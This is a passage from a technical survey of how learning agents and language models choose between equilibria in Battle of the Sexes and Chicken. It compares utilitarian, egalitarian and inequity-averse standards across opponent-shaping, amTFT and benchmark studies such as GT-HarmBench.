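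1. It calculates what each agent can guarantee itself. These two payoffs are the disagreement point.
2. It finds the arrangement that is best for the first agent and the one that is best for the second. If even an agent's best arrangement gives it no more than an equal share of the gains over the disagreement point, the algorithm chooses that arrangement and skips to step 5.
3. Otherwise, it finds weights for the two agents' payoffs that make these arrangements equally good. It then looks for an arrangement with a larger weighted total, as if a single controller moved both agents. If it finds one, the new arrangement replaces whichever of the old ones favours the same agent, and the step repeats.
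4. When the search finds nothing better, the agents alternate between the two remaining arrangements in the proportion that gives them equal gains.
5. The algorithm adds the threats that make the agents keep to the plan.

Each round of the search at least halves the area that could still contain a better answer, so the algorithm quickly gets as close to the egalitarian point as the user wants.

FolkEgal equalises the players' gains over the disagreement point, so its choice can differ from the one egalitarian welfare recommends. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes with *x* = 4, the row player can guarantee 4/3 and the column player 2/3. Under FolkEgal, they would therefore meet at B in two rounds out of nine and at S in the rest, with average payoffs of 2.44 and 1.78, each 1.11 above what that player can guarantee. An egalitarian who considers only the payoffs would have them meet at S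 every time.

In two of the grid games, the payoffs compare as follows:

| Grid game | Correlated equilibrium | Total | FolkEgal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 132.0 | 83.6, 83.6 | 167.2 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 74.2 | 37.2, 37.2 | 74.4 |

In the Chicken game, FolkEgal has one agent take the central path and wait beside the goal until the other catches up, so that they enter together. The agents take turns going first. This raises the total by more than a quarter, mostly because of the threats. Without them, the first agent would do better to go straight in. The game is symmetric, so a utilitarian algorithm with the same threats could not achieve a larger total.

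The two standards lead to different outcomes in the asymmetric game, where each step costs 10. In the correlated equilibrium, the second agent hangs back by one square, and both reach their goals at the same time. The second agent could instead step aside and let the first reach a nearer goal, which would give the first agent 85 and the second −10. FolkEgal uses this arrangement in about one round in ten, which is enough to equalise their payoffs.

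Stepping aside adds only 0.74 to the total, so the totals in the table are almost the same. A utilitarian would still want the second agent to step aside as often as possible. The second agent can guarantee itself 0 by standing still, so threats can push its average down almost to 0 but no lower. Among mixtures of these two arrangements, the largest total that threats can enforce is therefore just under 74.9, nearly all of it for the first agent. This is about 0.5 higher than FolkEgal's total, but the second agent would lose almost all of its 37.2.

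FolkEgal specifies when the agents take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied Q-learning agents that had no such instructions, with two to ten agents competing for a single prize in each round. The agents often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of how evenly they shared the rewards, but on every measure of turn-taking they scored worse than agents that acted at random, and on one they scored up to 92% lower. Similar average payoffs are therefore poor evidence that agents have learned to alternate.

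### Why two leaders crash

Some learning agents account for how their own behaviour will change what the other agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, showed that many such algorithms approximate a Stackelberg strategy, in which a player acts as a leader and chooses the action that gives them the highest payoff if the other player makes their best reply. In Chicken, a leader goes straight and expects the other driver to swerve, so the players crash if both act as leaders.

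In their version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Two leaders each expect 1 but get −100. Similarly, two leaders in Battle of the Sexes each go to their own favourite event and miss each other.

Levi and colleagues' solution is to keep the assumption that the other player will make a selfish best reply, but change what the agent maximises. If *y*\*(*x*) is the column player's best reply to the row player's strategy *x*, the row player chooses

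*x*\* = argmaxₓ *w*(*x*, *y*\*(*x*)),

which means the *x* that makes the welfare function *w* as large as possible. If *w* is the row player's own payoff, this is the Stackelberg strategy. Levi and colleagues also tried egalitarian welfare and a "fairness" function, which equals minus the gap between the payoffs. They call the resulting strategies a welfare equilibrium.

To see how this prevents the crash, suppose one driver goes straight with probability *p*. If *p* is above 1%, the other driver does better to swerve and gets −*p*. If *p* is below 1%, the other driver goes straight, and the first driver gets −1 or worse. The worse-off driver therefore does best when *p* is 1%. Both drivers make the same calculation, so each goes straight 1% of the time and gets an average payoff of −0.01.

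The results in four of their games, with payoffs rounded, were:

| Game | Both maximise their own payoff | Both maximise egalitarian welfare | Both minimise the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, crash pays −100 | −100, −100 | −0.01, −0.01 | not given |
| Chicken, crash pays −3 | −3, −3 | −0.33, −0.33 | not given |
| Battle of the Sexes, equilibria (2,1) and (1,2) | 0, 0 | no clear choice | 0.67, 0.67 |
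| "Eagle Game", equilibria (4,1) and (2,3) | −4, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The egalitarian drivers end up in the randomised equilibrium. Its payoffs are good in the first game only because the crash is so bad that a 1% risk is enough to make the other driver swerve. If the payoff from a crash is −3, each driver has to go straight a third of the time, and they crash in one encounter out of nine.

Minimising the gap also leads to the randomised equilibrium in the ordinary Battle of the Sexes. Each player gets 0.67 there, again less than the 1 they would get by giving in. The Eagle Game is a lopsided Battle of the Sexes in which both equilibria have a total payoff of 5. Egalitarian welfare works well in this game because the worse-off player clearly does better at one equilibrium than at the other.

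It would also work in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes with *x* = 4. The worse-off player gets 2 at S and 1 at B, whichever player imagines leading, so both go to S. But it would fail in the asymmetric Chicken game with *t* = 8. The row player would calculate that going straight half the time is just enough to make the column player swerve, for expected payoffs of 6 and 2.5. The column player would calculate that going straight two-thirds of the time is just enough to make the row player swerve, for expected payoffs of 2.67 and 4.67. Both plans seem better for the worse-off player than (2,5). But together they make up the randomised equilibrium, which gives the players only 2.67 and 2.5. If both maximised the total instead, the row player would go straight, the column player would swerve, and they would get (8,1).

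No single welfare function worked in every game, so Levi and colleagues added an algorithm called Welfare Function Search. It tries the three functions in batches of games, then uses those that earn the agent itself the highest payoff. When two such agents played Chicken, they learned to avoid the selfish function and used a mixture of the other two. Against a naive learner, which adjusts only to its opponent's current play, the algorithm settled on the selfish function and did as well as an ordinary opponent-shaping agent. Levi and colleagues count this as a strength, but an egalitarian would disagree, because the algorithm exploits opponents that give way and is fair only to those that would otherwise crash into it.

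*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an agent with a similar double standard. The agent's learning rule is itself trained. Training rewards the rule for the agent's own payoff when it faces other kinds of opponent, and for both agents' average payoff, a utilitarian standard, when it faces a copy of itself. The agent came first in a tournament of several games that included Chicken, both overall and when playing against itself. In that Chicken game, mutual swerving has the largest total payoff and is also best for the worse-off player, so the result does not show what the agent would do if the outcome with the largest total were not the best one for the worse-off player.

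An agent may also give way because it weighs losses heavily. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), learning agents with human-like loss aversion never did better than opponents of a different type in Battle of the Sexes.

### Fairness terms in rewards

Designers can also make agents care about fairness by adjusting their rewards. The most common method borrows Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. For two agents, *i* and *j*, it replaces agent *i*'s reward *r*ᵢ with

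*r*ᵢ − *α* max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − *β* max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0),

where *e* is a running score of each agent's recent rewards. At each step, the score shrinks by a fixed proportion and the new reward is added to it. A related method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between the agents' scores differs from a target, which can be equality.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, argue that these methods can backfire when some agents can earn more than others. They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers. The column player's previous conviction adds five years to each of their sentences.

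| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both cooperate, the column player's payoff is 5 below the row player's. Defecting raises the column player's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap to 2, which reduces the penalty for being behind by 3*α*. The fairness term therefore makes defecting *more* attractive, and this effect grows with the column player's dislike of being behind.

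Their remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing relative to its own range:

(*e* − *e*ₘᵢₙ)/(*e*ₘₐₓ − *e*ₘᵢₙ).

The actual rewards stay the same, and only the comparison changes. With each player's worst sentence set at 0 and their best at 1, the matrix becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

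Mutual cooperation now counts as equal. A column player who defects against a cooperator still gains 1 but incurs a penalty of *β* for being ahead, so cooperating is better if *β* is above 1.

Demir and colleagues tested the idea in two simulated environments. In one, Coins, two agents each have their own colour of coin, and an agent that takes the other's coins harms it. One agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Agents without a fairness term took coins of both colours and earned about nothing on average. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but with the revised version both agents collected only their own coins.

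In Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Agents could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the penalty for being behind was so large that the low earners stopped moving. Under social value orientation, they fired mainly at the high earners, which reduced the gap. The revised methods removed both problems, but they also gave agents individual fairness weights and let them rely on local information, so these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from normalising.

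Fairness terms require agents to know or estimate each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own rewards and apply it to what it saw others do. This was enough for cooperation in three simulated environments where all agents valued the same things equally. The settings with the highest total reward often left one agent with almost nothing, so Mohamed et al. also used the product of the agents' rewards to choose between settings.

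Their method would work badly in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, where the players value the events differently. The row player gets 4 from meeting at B and would estimate that the column player does too. The column player gets 2 from meeting at S and 1 from meeting at B, and would estimate the same payoffs for the row player. Even if both wanted the largest total, each would conclude that their own favourite event was better for both.

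Demir and colleagues' games are social dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation is better for each agent than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. Some Chicken games meet these conditions, with swerving as cooperation. The asymmetric Chicken game with *t* = 8 does not, because the row player gets an average of 5 from taking turns but only 4 from mutual swerving. Battle of the Sexes has no outcome that corresponds to mutual cooperation.

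The warning about raw rewards still applies to equilibrium selection, since a column player who dislikes being behind may prefer missing the row player to meeting at B. But normalising does not settle where the players should meet. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes with *x* = 4, it turns (4,1) into (1, 0.5) and (2,2) into (0.5, 1), so the two equilibria have the same gap and the same lower payoff. A normalised egalitarian rule chooses B when *x* is above 4. In the asymmetric Chicken game, it favours the row player's equilibrium over the column player's when *t* is above 10. The Nash product has the same thresholds, so normalising removes the protection that the ordinary egalitarian rule gives the column player. Levi and colleagues suggest a different way to make egalitarian welfare independent of units, which also produces a tie at *x* = 4.

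Demir and colleagues' formula has another problem in repeated games, because it uses the highest and lowest scores an agent has had so far rather than those it could have had. Suppose two agents meet at B in every round, so one gets 1 each time and the other gets 4. Both running scores start at 0 and keep rising, so each agent's current score is always its highest so far and its normalised score is 1. The fairness term would then treat the two agents as equally well off.

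## Agents trained separately to follow different standards

A built-in rule for choosing between equilibria works only if both agents have the same one. Two companies that train negotiating agents separately may build in different rules and discover this only when the agents meet. Stastny and colleagues devised their asymmetric Battle of the Sexes to study this problem.

### Bargaining problems and normative disagreement

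They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. Battle of the Sexes and Chicken are both bargaining problems. Most earlier research on cooperation between learning agents used games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where one cooperative outcome stands out and separately trained agents have little to disagree about.

Normative disagreement arises when developers train agents to follow different welfare functions, each of which a reasonable person could defend. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of (4,1) at B and (2,2) at S, a utilitarian agent goes to B and an egalitarian agent goes to S. Both get 0, the worst result by either standard.

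The agents can fail to coordinate even if neither is selfish. Suppose the row player is egalitarian and the column player is utilitarian. The row player goes to S, although it would get more at B, and the column player goes to B, although it would get more at S. They miss each other because each gives way. In the asymmetric Chicken game, the same two agents would both swerve and get 4 each. If they swapped standards, both would go straight and crash.

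More capable agents will not necessarily avoid such failures. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that learning well and bargaining well are separate skills, and gives different notions of fairness as one reason intelligent actors end up in conflict.

### The environments

Stastny and colleagues tested agents in two bargaining problems, the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, repeated many times, and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game. In this version of the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both agents must step onto a "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement coin".

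Total welfare is highest when the agents always collect Cooperation coins. Under a standard that also accounts for inequality, the agent who benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

For comparison, they also used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, where agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

### The algorithms

The first algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), is an early form of opponent shaping and has no explicit welfare function. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, the first agent updates its own by

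*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *δ*∇₁*V*₁ + *δη*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

Here *δ* and *η* are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a value changes with each agent's strategy. The middle term is ordinary learning, which moves the agent towards a higher payoff. The last term estimates how a change in the agent's strategy will alter what the other agent learns next, and how that will affect the agent's own payoff.

The second algorithm, amTFT(*w*), does take a welfare function, *w*. It generalises approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich published in 2017 and which used only the utilitarian standard. The agent first learns cooperative policies for both players that together maximise *w*, and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, it compares what the partner earned from each move with what the cooperative move would have earned. If the partner gains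 too much by departing from the cooperative policy, the agent switches to the punishment policy for a while.

Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents on the utilitarian standard and others on an inequity-averse one,

*V*₁ + *V*₂ − *β* × (gap between the players),

where the gap is the average difference between running scores of recent rewards. They chose this standard mainly because ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. It is closer to egalitarian welfare than it looks. If we measure the gap simply as the difference between *V*₁ and *V*₂, then at *β* = 1 the formula equals twice the smaller payoff, so it ranks outcomes exactly as an egalitarian does. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, it favours S whenever *β* is above 1/3.

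To measure success without taking sides, they scored each outcome by whichever standard rated it more highly:

score = max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)] / [best possible *w* − *w*(failure)].

Always meeting at B scores 1 because it is the best outcome by the utilitarian standard. Always meeting at S gives only four-fifths of the largest total, but it also scores 1 because it is the best outcome by the inequity-averse standard. Always missing each other scores 0.

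### Results in the Battle of the Sexes

In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from another training run. The most detailed payoffs come from a working draft of March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, which reports averages over 40 training runs, or 40 random pairings for LOLA in cross-play:

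| Agents | Row gets | Column gets | Rounds in which they met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 | nearly 100% |
| Both utilitarian, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Both inequity-averse, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Both inequity-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| One of each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |

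The last column shows the share of rounds in which the agents coordinated on an equilibrium, calculated from the payoffs. Adding half the row player's payoff to the column player's payoff gives 3 at either equilibrium and 0 at a mismatch, so the share is the average of this sum divided by 3.

Training the agents separately did little harm when they shared a standard. When their standards differed, they never met, regardless of which player had which standard. The utilitarian training was less reliable than the table suggests, because according to the later paper, the agents in some utilitarian runs learned to meet at S instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. A careful developer would probably do the same, since the error shows up in self-play. Without that check, two agents with the same intended standard could also fail to meet.

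### Why LOLA fails without a standard

LOLA agents usually coordinated with the partner they trained with, but different pairs settled on different patterns. Their strategies depended only on the previous round's actions, which is enough to play B every time, play S every time, or alternate. Playing B every time is the best outcome by the utilitarian standard, playing S every time by the egalitarian standard, and alternating by the Nash product. An agent therefore behaves as if it had a standard, although nobody gave it one, and an agent from another run may behave as if it had a different one.

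LOLA also tends to produce strategies like tit-for-tat, which punish departures from the expected pattern. That helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the separately trained pairs cooperated. But in the Battle of the Sexes, an agent can punish a partner for following a different but equally cooperative pattern. In cross-play, the LOLA agents met in about 45% of rounds, almost the same as the 44% that players would achieve in the randomised equilibrium, so their training helped them coordinate with unfamiliar partners no better than randomising would.

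The LOLA results from the asymmetric Coin Game are less informative because nearly all the runs reached roughly egalitarian outcomes. The researchers labelled the slightly less equal ones "utilitarian" for comparison, but the two groups differed so little that pairing agents across them caused few additional failures.

Agents with the same goal can still fail when they follow incompatible conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model. One copy learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

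### Mistaking another standard for defection

In the Battle of the Sexes, amTFT agents with different standards do not punish each other. If the column player goes to S while the utilitarian row player goes to B, the column player gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get at B. Because the column player gains nothing from the move, the row player does not count it as defection and keeps going to B, so the two never meet.

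In the asymmetric Coin Game, the algorithm does mistake a different standard for defection. An inequity-averse agent that takes a Disagreement coin gains from doing so. Its utilitarian partner treats this as cheating and punishes it by preventing either of them from collecting coins. The average scores in cross-play were:

| | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
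| **First agent utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First agent inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Different standards were disastrous when the first agent was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, but harmless when the standards were swapped. The rules of the game may explain this, assuming the first agent is the one that benefits more from Cooperation coins. An inequity-averse second agent takes Disagreement coins, which its utilitarian partner will not tolerate. If the second agent is utilitarian, it never takes them, so its inequity-averse partner has nothing to object to. As in Chicken, agents with different standards clash only when each holds the standard that favours itself rather than its partner.

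### Agents that can change standards

Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on what it has observed. Their example, amTFT(*W*), replaces the single welfare function *w* with a set of acceptable ones, *W*:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner departs from the expected policy, the agent first checks whether the partner is simply following another welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own set.
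3. If the partner's behaviour does not fit another welfare function and counts as defection, the agent punishes it as before.

Suppose both agents accept both standards, choose between them with equal probability, and notice a mismatch after one round. Each draw has a one-half chance of matching, so they average one mismatched round before settling. They are equally likely to settle at B or S, so their expected payoffs are about 3 and 1.5 per round over a long game. If the row player accepts only the utilitarian standard, the column player keeps drawing until it chooses that standard too, which again takes one mismatched round on average.

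In the Battle of the Sexes experiments, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing had scored 0.12. Making the inequity-averse agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the utilitarian agent flexible instead raised it to 0.91. Two flexible agents also scored 0.91.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one always ends up following the inflexible agent's standard. The working draft shows this with a simpler procedure, in which the agents announce their sets before playing and choose at random from the standards they share. Consider a row player deciding whether to accept only the utilitarian standard, and a column player deciding whether to accept only the inequity-averse one:

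| | Column accepts both | Column accepts only inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts only utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken in which being flexible corresponds to swerving. Each agent does better by being inflexible if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if neither is flexible. Mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium, so developers face the original problem again when they choose their agents' sets.

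The new game is less harmful than the old one, though. In its randomised equilibrium, each side is inflexible a third of the time, so they fail to coordinate in one case in nine. The average payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33, exactly twice those in the original game's randomised equilibrium.

Stastny and colleagues write that when an agent adds standards to its set, neither player is made worse off. This is true if the partner is inflexible. But if the row player already accepts both standards, a column player that starts accepting both lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1.5.

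An agent can also exploit a partner without being completely inflexible. Suppose both players accept either standard, but the row player draws the utilitarian one 90% of the time while the column player draws each one 50% of the time. They match on half of their draws, but nine out of ten matches are at B, so the row player gets 3.8 per round and the column player gets 1.1. If the column player responds by drawing its favourite standard 90% of the time, they match on only 18% of draws and fail to match about four or five times before settling.

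Sharing a standard also has no downside in a pure coordination game, where the players get (1,1) from meeting at either place, so accepting both places is never worse than insisting on one. The trade-off arises only when the players prefer different equilibria.

### A limit on what inflexible agents can get

An appendix to the 2021 paper gives a more general argument for the trade-off. Suppose the row player follows an equilibrium policy for meeting at B, and the column player follows one for meeting at S. The row player would get 2 by going along with S, and it cannot get more against this column player, because S would not be an equilibrium if it could. For the same reason, the column player cannot get more than the 1 it would get by going along with B. No pair of such policies can therefore give the agents more than (2,1).

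If the column player adapts to B, the row player gets 4, which breaks this limit. But the row player then has no reason to accept S, so the column player's policy no longer supports an equilibrium there. The appendix states the limit for any pairing of standards, but the argument works only if each agent holds the standard that favours itself.

Many policies do much worse than the limit. If each agent permanently punishes any departure from its own norm, the two can end up punishing each other for the rest of the game.

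*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a way to guarantee at least (2,1). Players submit computer programs that can read each other's code, and each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults would lead to an outcome that both players could improve on, each program lists the improvements it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's code. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the programs play their defaults.

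The main result is that a player loses nothing by accepting improvements that raise the other player only to the lowest payoff the other gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome, provided they are sure that the other will not punish them for it. Offering more is risky, because the other player might then refuse the outcomes that the first player likes best. If both accept the safe improvements, each gets at least their lowest Pareto-optimal payoff, which in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes is 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. One lottery that gives exactly these payoffs sends the players to B a third of the time, to S a third of the time, and to different places otherwise.

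This guarantee protects the players from the worst outcome but weakens their reasons to compromise. In the table of flexible and inflexible agents, it would replace (0,0) with (2,1). The row player would get 2 against an inflexible partner whether or not it was flexible, and would still do better against a flexible partner by being inflexible. The column player would face the same incentives. If both were inflexible, their total could be as low as 3, less than at either equilibrium.

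### Unknown payoffs and unlisted standards

The 2021 experiments assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards. This is a strong assumption, because people have reasons to misrepresent what they want. It also hides a source of disagreement, since two utilitarian agents can choose different equilibria if they convert the players' payoffs into common units differently.

Mohamed and colleagues had each agent judge the others' outcomes by its own reward model, so agents did not need to know each other's rewards. In one test, five agents shared the work of cleaning a river so that apples would grow, and two of them valued each apple twice as much as the others did. Agents that used their own model divided the rewards more evenly than agents that saw everyone's true rewards, and the total was similar. But under both methods, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others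 and so got about twice the reward. A utilitarian would have given them more apples, and an egalitarian would have given them fewer. The agents also trained together, so the test does not show how they would do with agents they had not trained with.

Another limitation is that amTFT(*W*) can recognise only the standards on its list, and its programmers wrote the procedure for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate about principles themselves. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) moves towards this with language-model agents that share a renewable resource, propose norms in their own words and vote on them, so nobody has to list the possible norms in advance. But voting requires a group that already accepts the procedure, and two agents that disagree would tie.

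Agents can also learn to adapt without any list. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that training against a varied set of partners was enough for agents to learn to work out a good response to a new partner during play. This made them susceptible to pressure from their partners, and mutual pressure led them to cooperate. In a bargaining problem, an inflexible partner could exploit this to choose the outcome, because the best response to an agent that always goes to B is to go to B.

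An earlier experiment, reported in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), found behaviour of this kind. Agents trained to respond well to partners with varied social preferences tended to give way to defectors by cooperating, and to take advantage of cooperators by defecting.

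## Tests of language models

Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a welfare function, but developers do not normally give language models one. If a language model tends to favour the larger total or the worse-off player, that tendency comes from its general training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Several groups have had language models play Battle of the Sexes and Chicken, but mostly measured how often the models coordinate rather than which equilibrium they favour.

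### High-stakes stories

*GT-HarmBench* is the largest of these tests, with 1,535 scenarios, including 141 of Battle of the Sexes and 379 of Chicken. In each scenario, two decision-makers, such as the defence ministers of rival states, face a choice with serious consequences. A model reads a story of about 300 words from one side's point of view and recommends an action, and separately does the same for the other side. The stories describe the outcomes in words, without numerical payoffs.

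On average across fifteen models, both sides swerved in 77% of the Chicken scenarios. In Battle of the Sexes, two copies of the same model met at an outcome with the largest total in only 47% of scenarios, slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Story, paired with its own copy | Payoff matrix only, paired with its own copy | Story, change when paired with other models |
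|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68% | 11% | −9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 28% | −3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 23% | +22 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 94% | +12 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 36% | +21 points |
| Average of all models | 47% | 23% | +6 points |

Two players who insist on their favourite equally often can meet at most half the time. The stories must therefore have given the two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus something to agree on, such as an option that seemed safer or that both stories mentioned first. When the researchers replaced the stories with a payoff matrix and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", the copies met only 11% of the time, as they would if each insisted on its favourite about 94% of the time.

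The 94% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, is less impressive than it looks. When given only the matrix, the model also matched its copy in every game where all matches were equally good, but failed in every game where one option was plainly best for both players. A model that always picks the same label would produce this pattern.

Pairing different models helped in Battle of the Sexes. A model that usually insists on its preferred option fails to coordinate with a copy of itself but can coordinate with a partner that gives way more often. Stastny and colleagues' agents, by contrast, never coordinated when their standards differed. In *GT-HarmBench*, no model knew who its partner was, and the researchers formed the mixed pairs afterwards from existing answers. Across all six types of game, mixed pairs did 6 points worse than pairs of copies.

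### Why symmetric games hide the choice

These results show how well the models coordinate, but not whether they prefer a larger total or a better result for the worse-off player. The equilibria of a symmetric Battle of the Sexes have the same total, minimum and Nash product, so a utilitarian model and an egalitarian one have no reason to act differently. Some of the benchmark's generated payoffs are not exactly symmetric, but the three standards select the same outcomes in every scenario outside Chicken.

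The researchers chose symmetric games to study the strategic problem without differences in power or information between the players. They also point out that the best outcomes in Battle of the Sexes depend only on how the players rank the outcomes, not on the exact payoffs. This makes comparisons between models more reliable, but whether the utilitarian and the egalitarian choose the same equilibrium depends on the exact payoffs. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the players rank the outcomes in the same order whether the row player's payoff at B is 2.5 or 1,000, yet the utilitarian switches from S to B when that payoff passes 3.

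The standards favor different outcomes in about 23 of the Chicken scenarios. In these, the total is largest when one side goes straight alone, but the worse-off player does better when both swerve. Copies of Claude 4.5 Opus both swerved in 97% of all Chicken scenarios but reached the largest total in only 92%. One side hardly ever went straight alone, so the copies must have both swerved in most of the 23.

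This is weak evidence that the model favours equality. The game is symmetric, so two copies trying to maximise the total have no obvious way to decide which of them should go straight. Swerving is also the cautious choice, and the stories included no numbers to calculate a total from. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, so choosing it doesn't show which equilibrium a model prefers.

The models' explanations also do not show whether the models favor total welfare or equality. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,255 explanations from four models, across all six types of game. Appeals to total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the outcome had the largest total than when it did not, and appeals to fairness or the worst-off were 13 points more common. In most scenarios both kinds of reasoning lead to the same action, so a model can use either without choosing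 between them.

*GT-HarmBench* predicts that its findings will carry over to asymmetric versions of the same games. That may be true of how readily models cooperate, but it is doubtful for equilibrium selection. When Bigoni and colleagues made one player in Chicken stronger, people eventually reached an equilibrium almost twice as often.

### Messages, contracts and mediators

The researchers also tested whether extra information would improve the outcomes. For six models, they added a sentence or two to every story:

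- **Message:** the other side says that it will take a particular action.
- **Contract:** the other side has signed a binding agreement to take that action.
- **Mediator:** a respected independent mediator privately recommends an action to the reader.
- **Penalties:** both sides have signed a contract that punishes them for departing from a particular action.
- **Payments:** the other side offers the reader money for taking a particular action.

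In every case, the action was that player's part in the outcome with the largest Nash product. Without any additions, the six models reached the largest total in 62% of scenarios. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, the contract by 3, and the others by amounts in between. An ICML abstract for *GT-HarmBench* gives the largest improvement as 18%, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

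In Chicken, messages raised the share of crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. A model that learns the other side will swerve does best to go straight. But each side was assured that the other would swerve, so both often went straight. A real contract that bound one side to swerve would prevent these crashes. The contract result is therefore weak evidence about the danger of real contracts, although it shows that the models often exploit the other side's commitment.

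With a real contract, the outcome would depend heavily on which player was bound. In the asymmetric Chicken game, binding the column player to swerve leads to (8,1), which a utilitarian would choose, while binding the row player to swerve leads to (2,5), which an egalitarian would choose.

The mediator also differs from those that game theorists study, because it usually told both players in Chicken to swerve. That advice is not a correlated equilibrium, since a player who understood the scheme would gain by going straight. The mediator's success therefore depended on the models' willingness to take advice, and people in experiments follow recommendations less readily when they would gain by disobeying. In Battle of the Sexes, the mediator's advice selects the equilibrium, so a model's own preference can't be inferred from its following the advice.

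### Repeated play

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five older models, including GPT-4, in repeated games. Their Battle of the Sexes lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of (10,7) or (7,10) when the players chose the same option and zero for both otherwise.

GPT-4 did well against partners that always chose the same option, but badly against a simple program that alternated. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two made the same choice in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 would earn 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had alternated as well, each would have earned 85. Alternation is better for both total welfare and equality, so GPT-4's behaviour was a failure to coordinate, not a sign that it preferred one standard to the other.

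GPT-4 could predict what the alternating program would do, but it did not act on the prediction. Akata and colleagues found that it coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt also improved coordination with human players and made them more likely to think they were playing another person.

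Later models have adapted to their partners without this prompt, though not always well. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models coordinated better as the rounds went on, but they did much worse when the prompt described them as selfish.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used the same software to test whether communication helps. They had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play more than 1,400 games of Battle of the Sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with payoffs of (10,7) and (7,10). In half the conditions, the players exchanged messages before each round.

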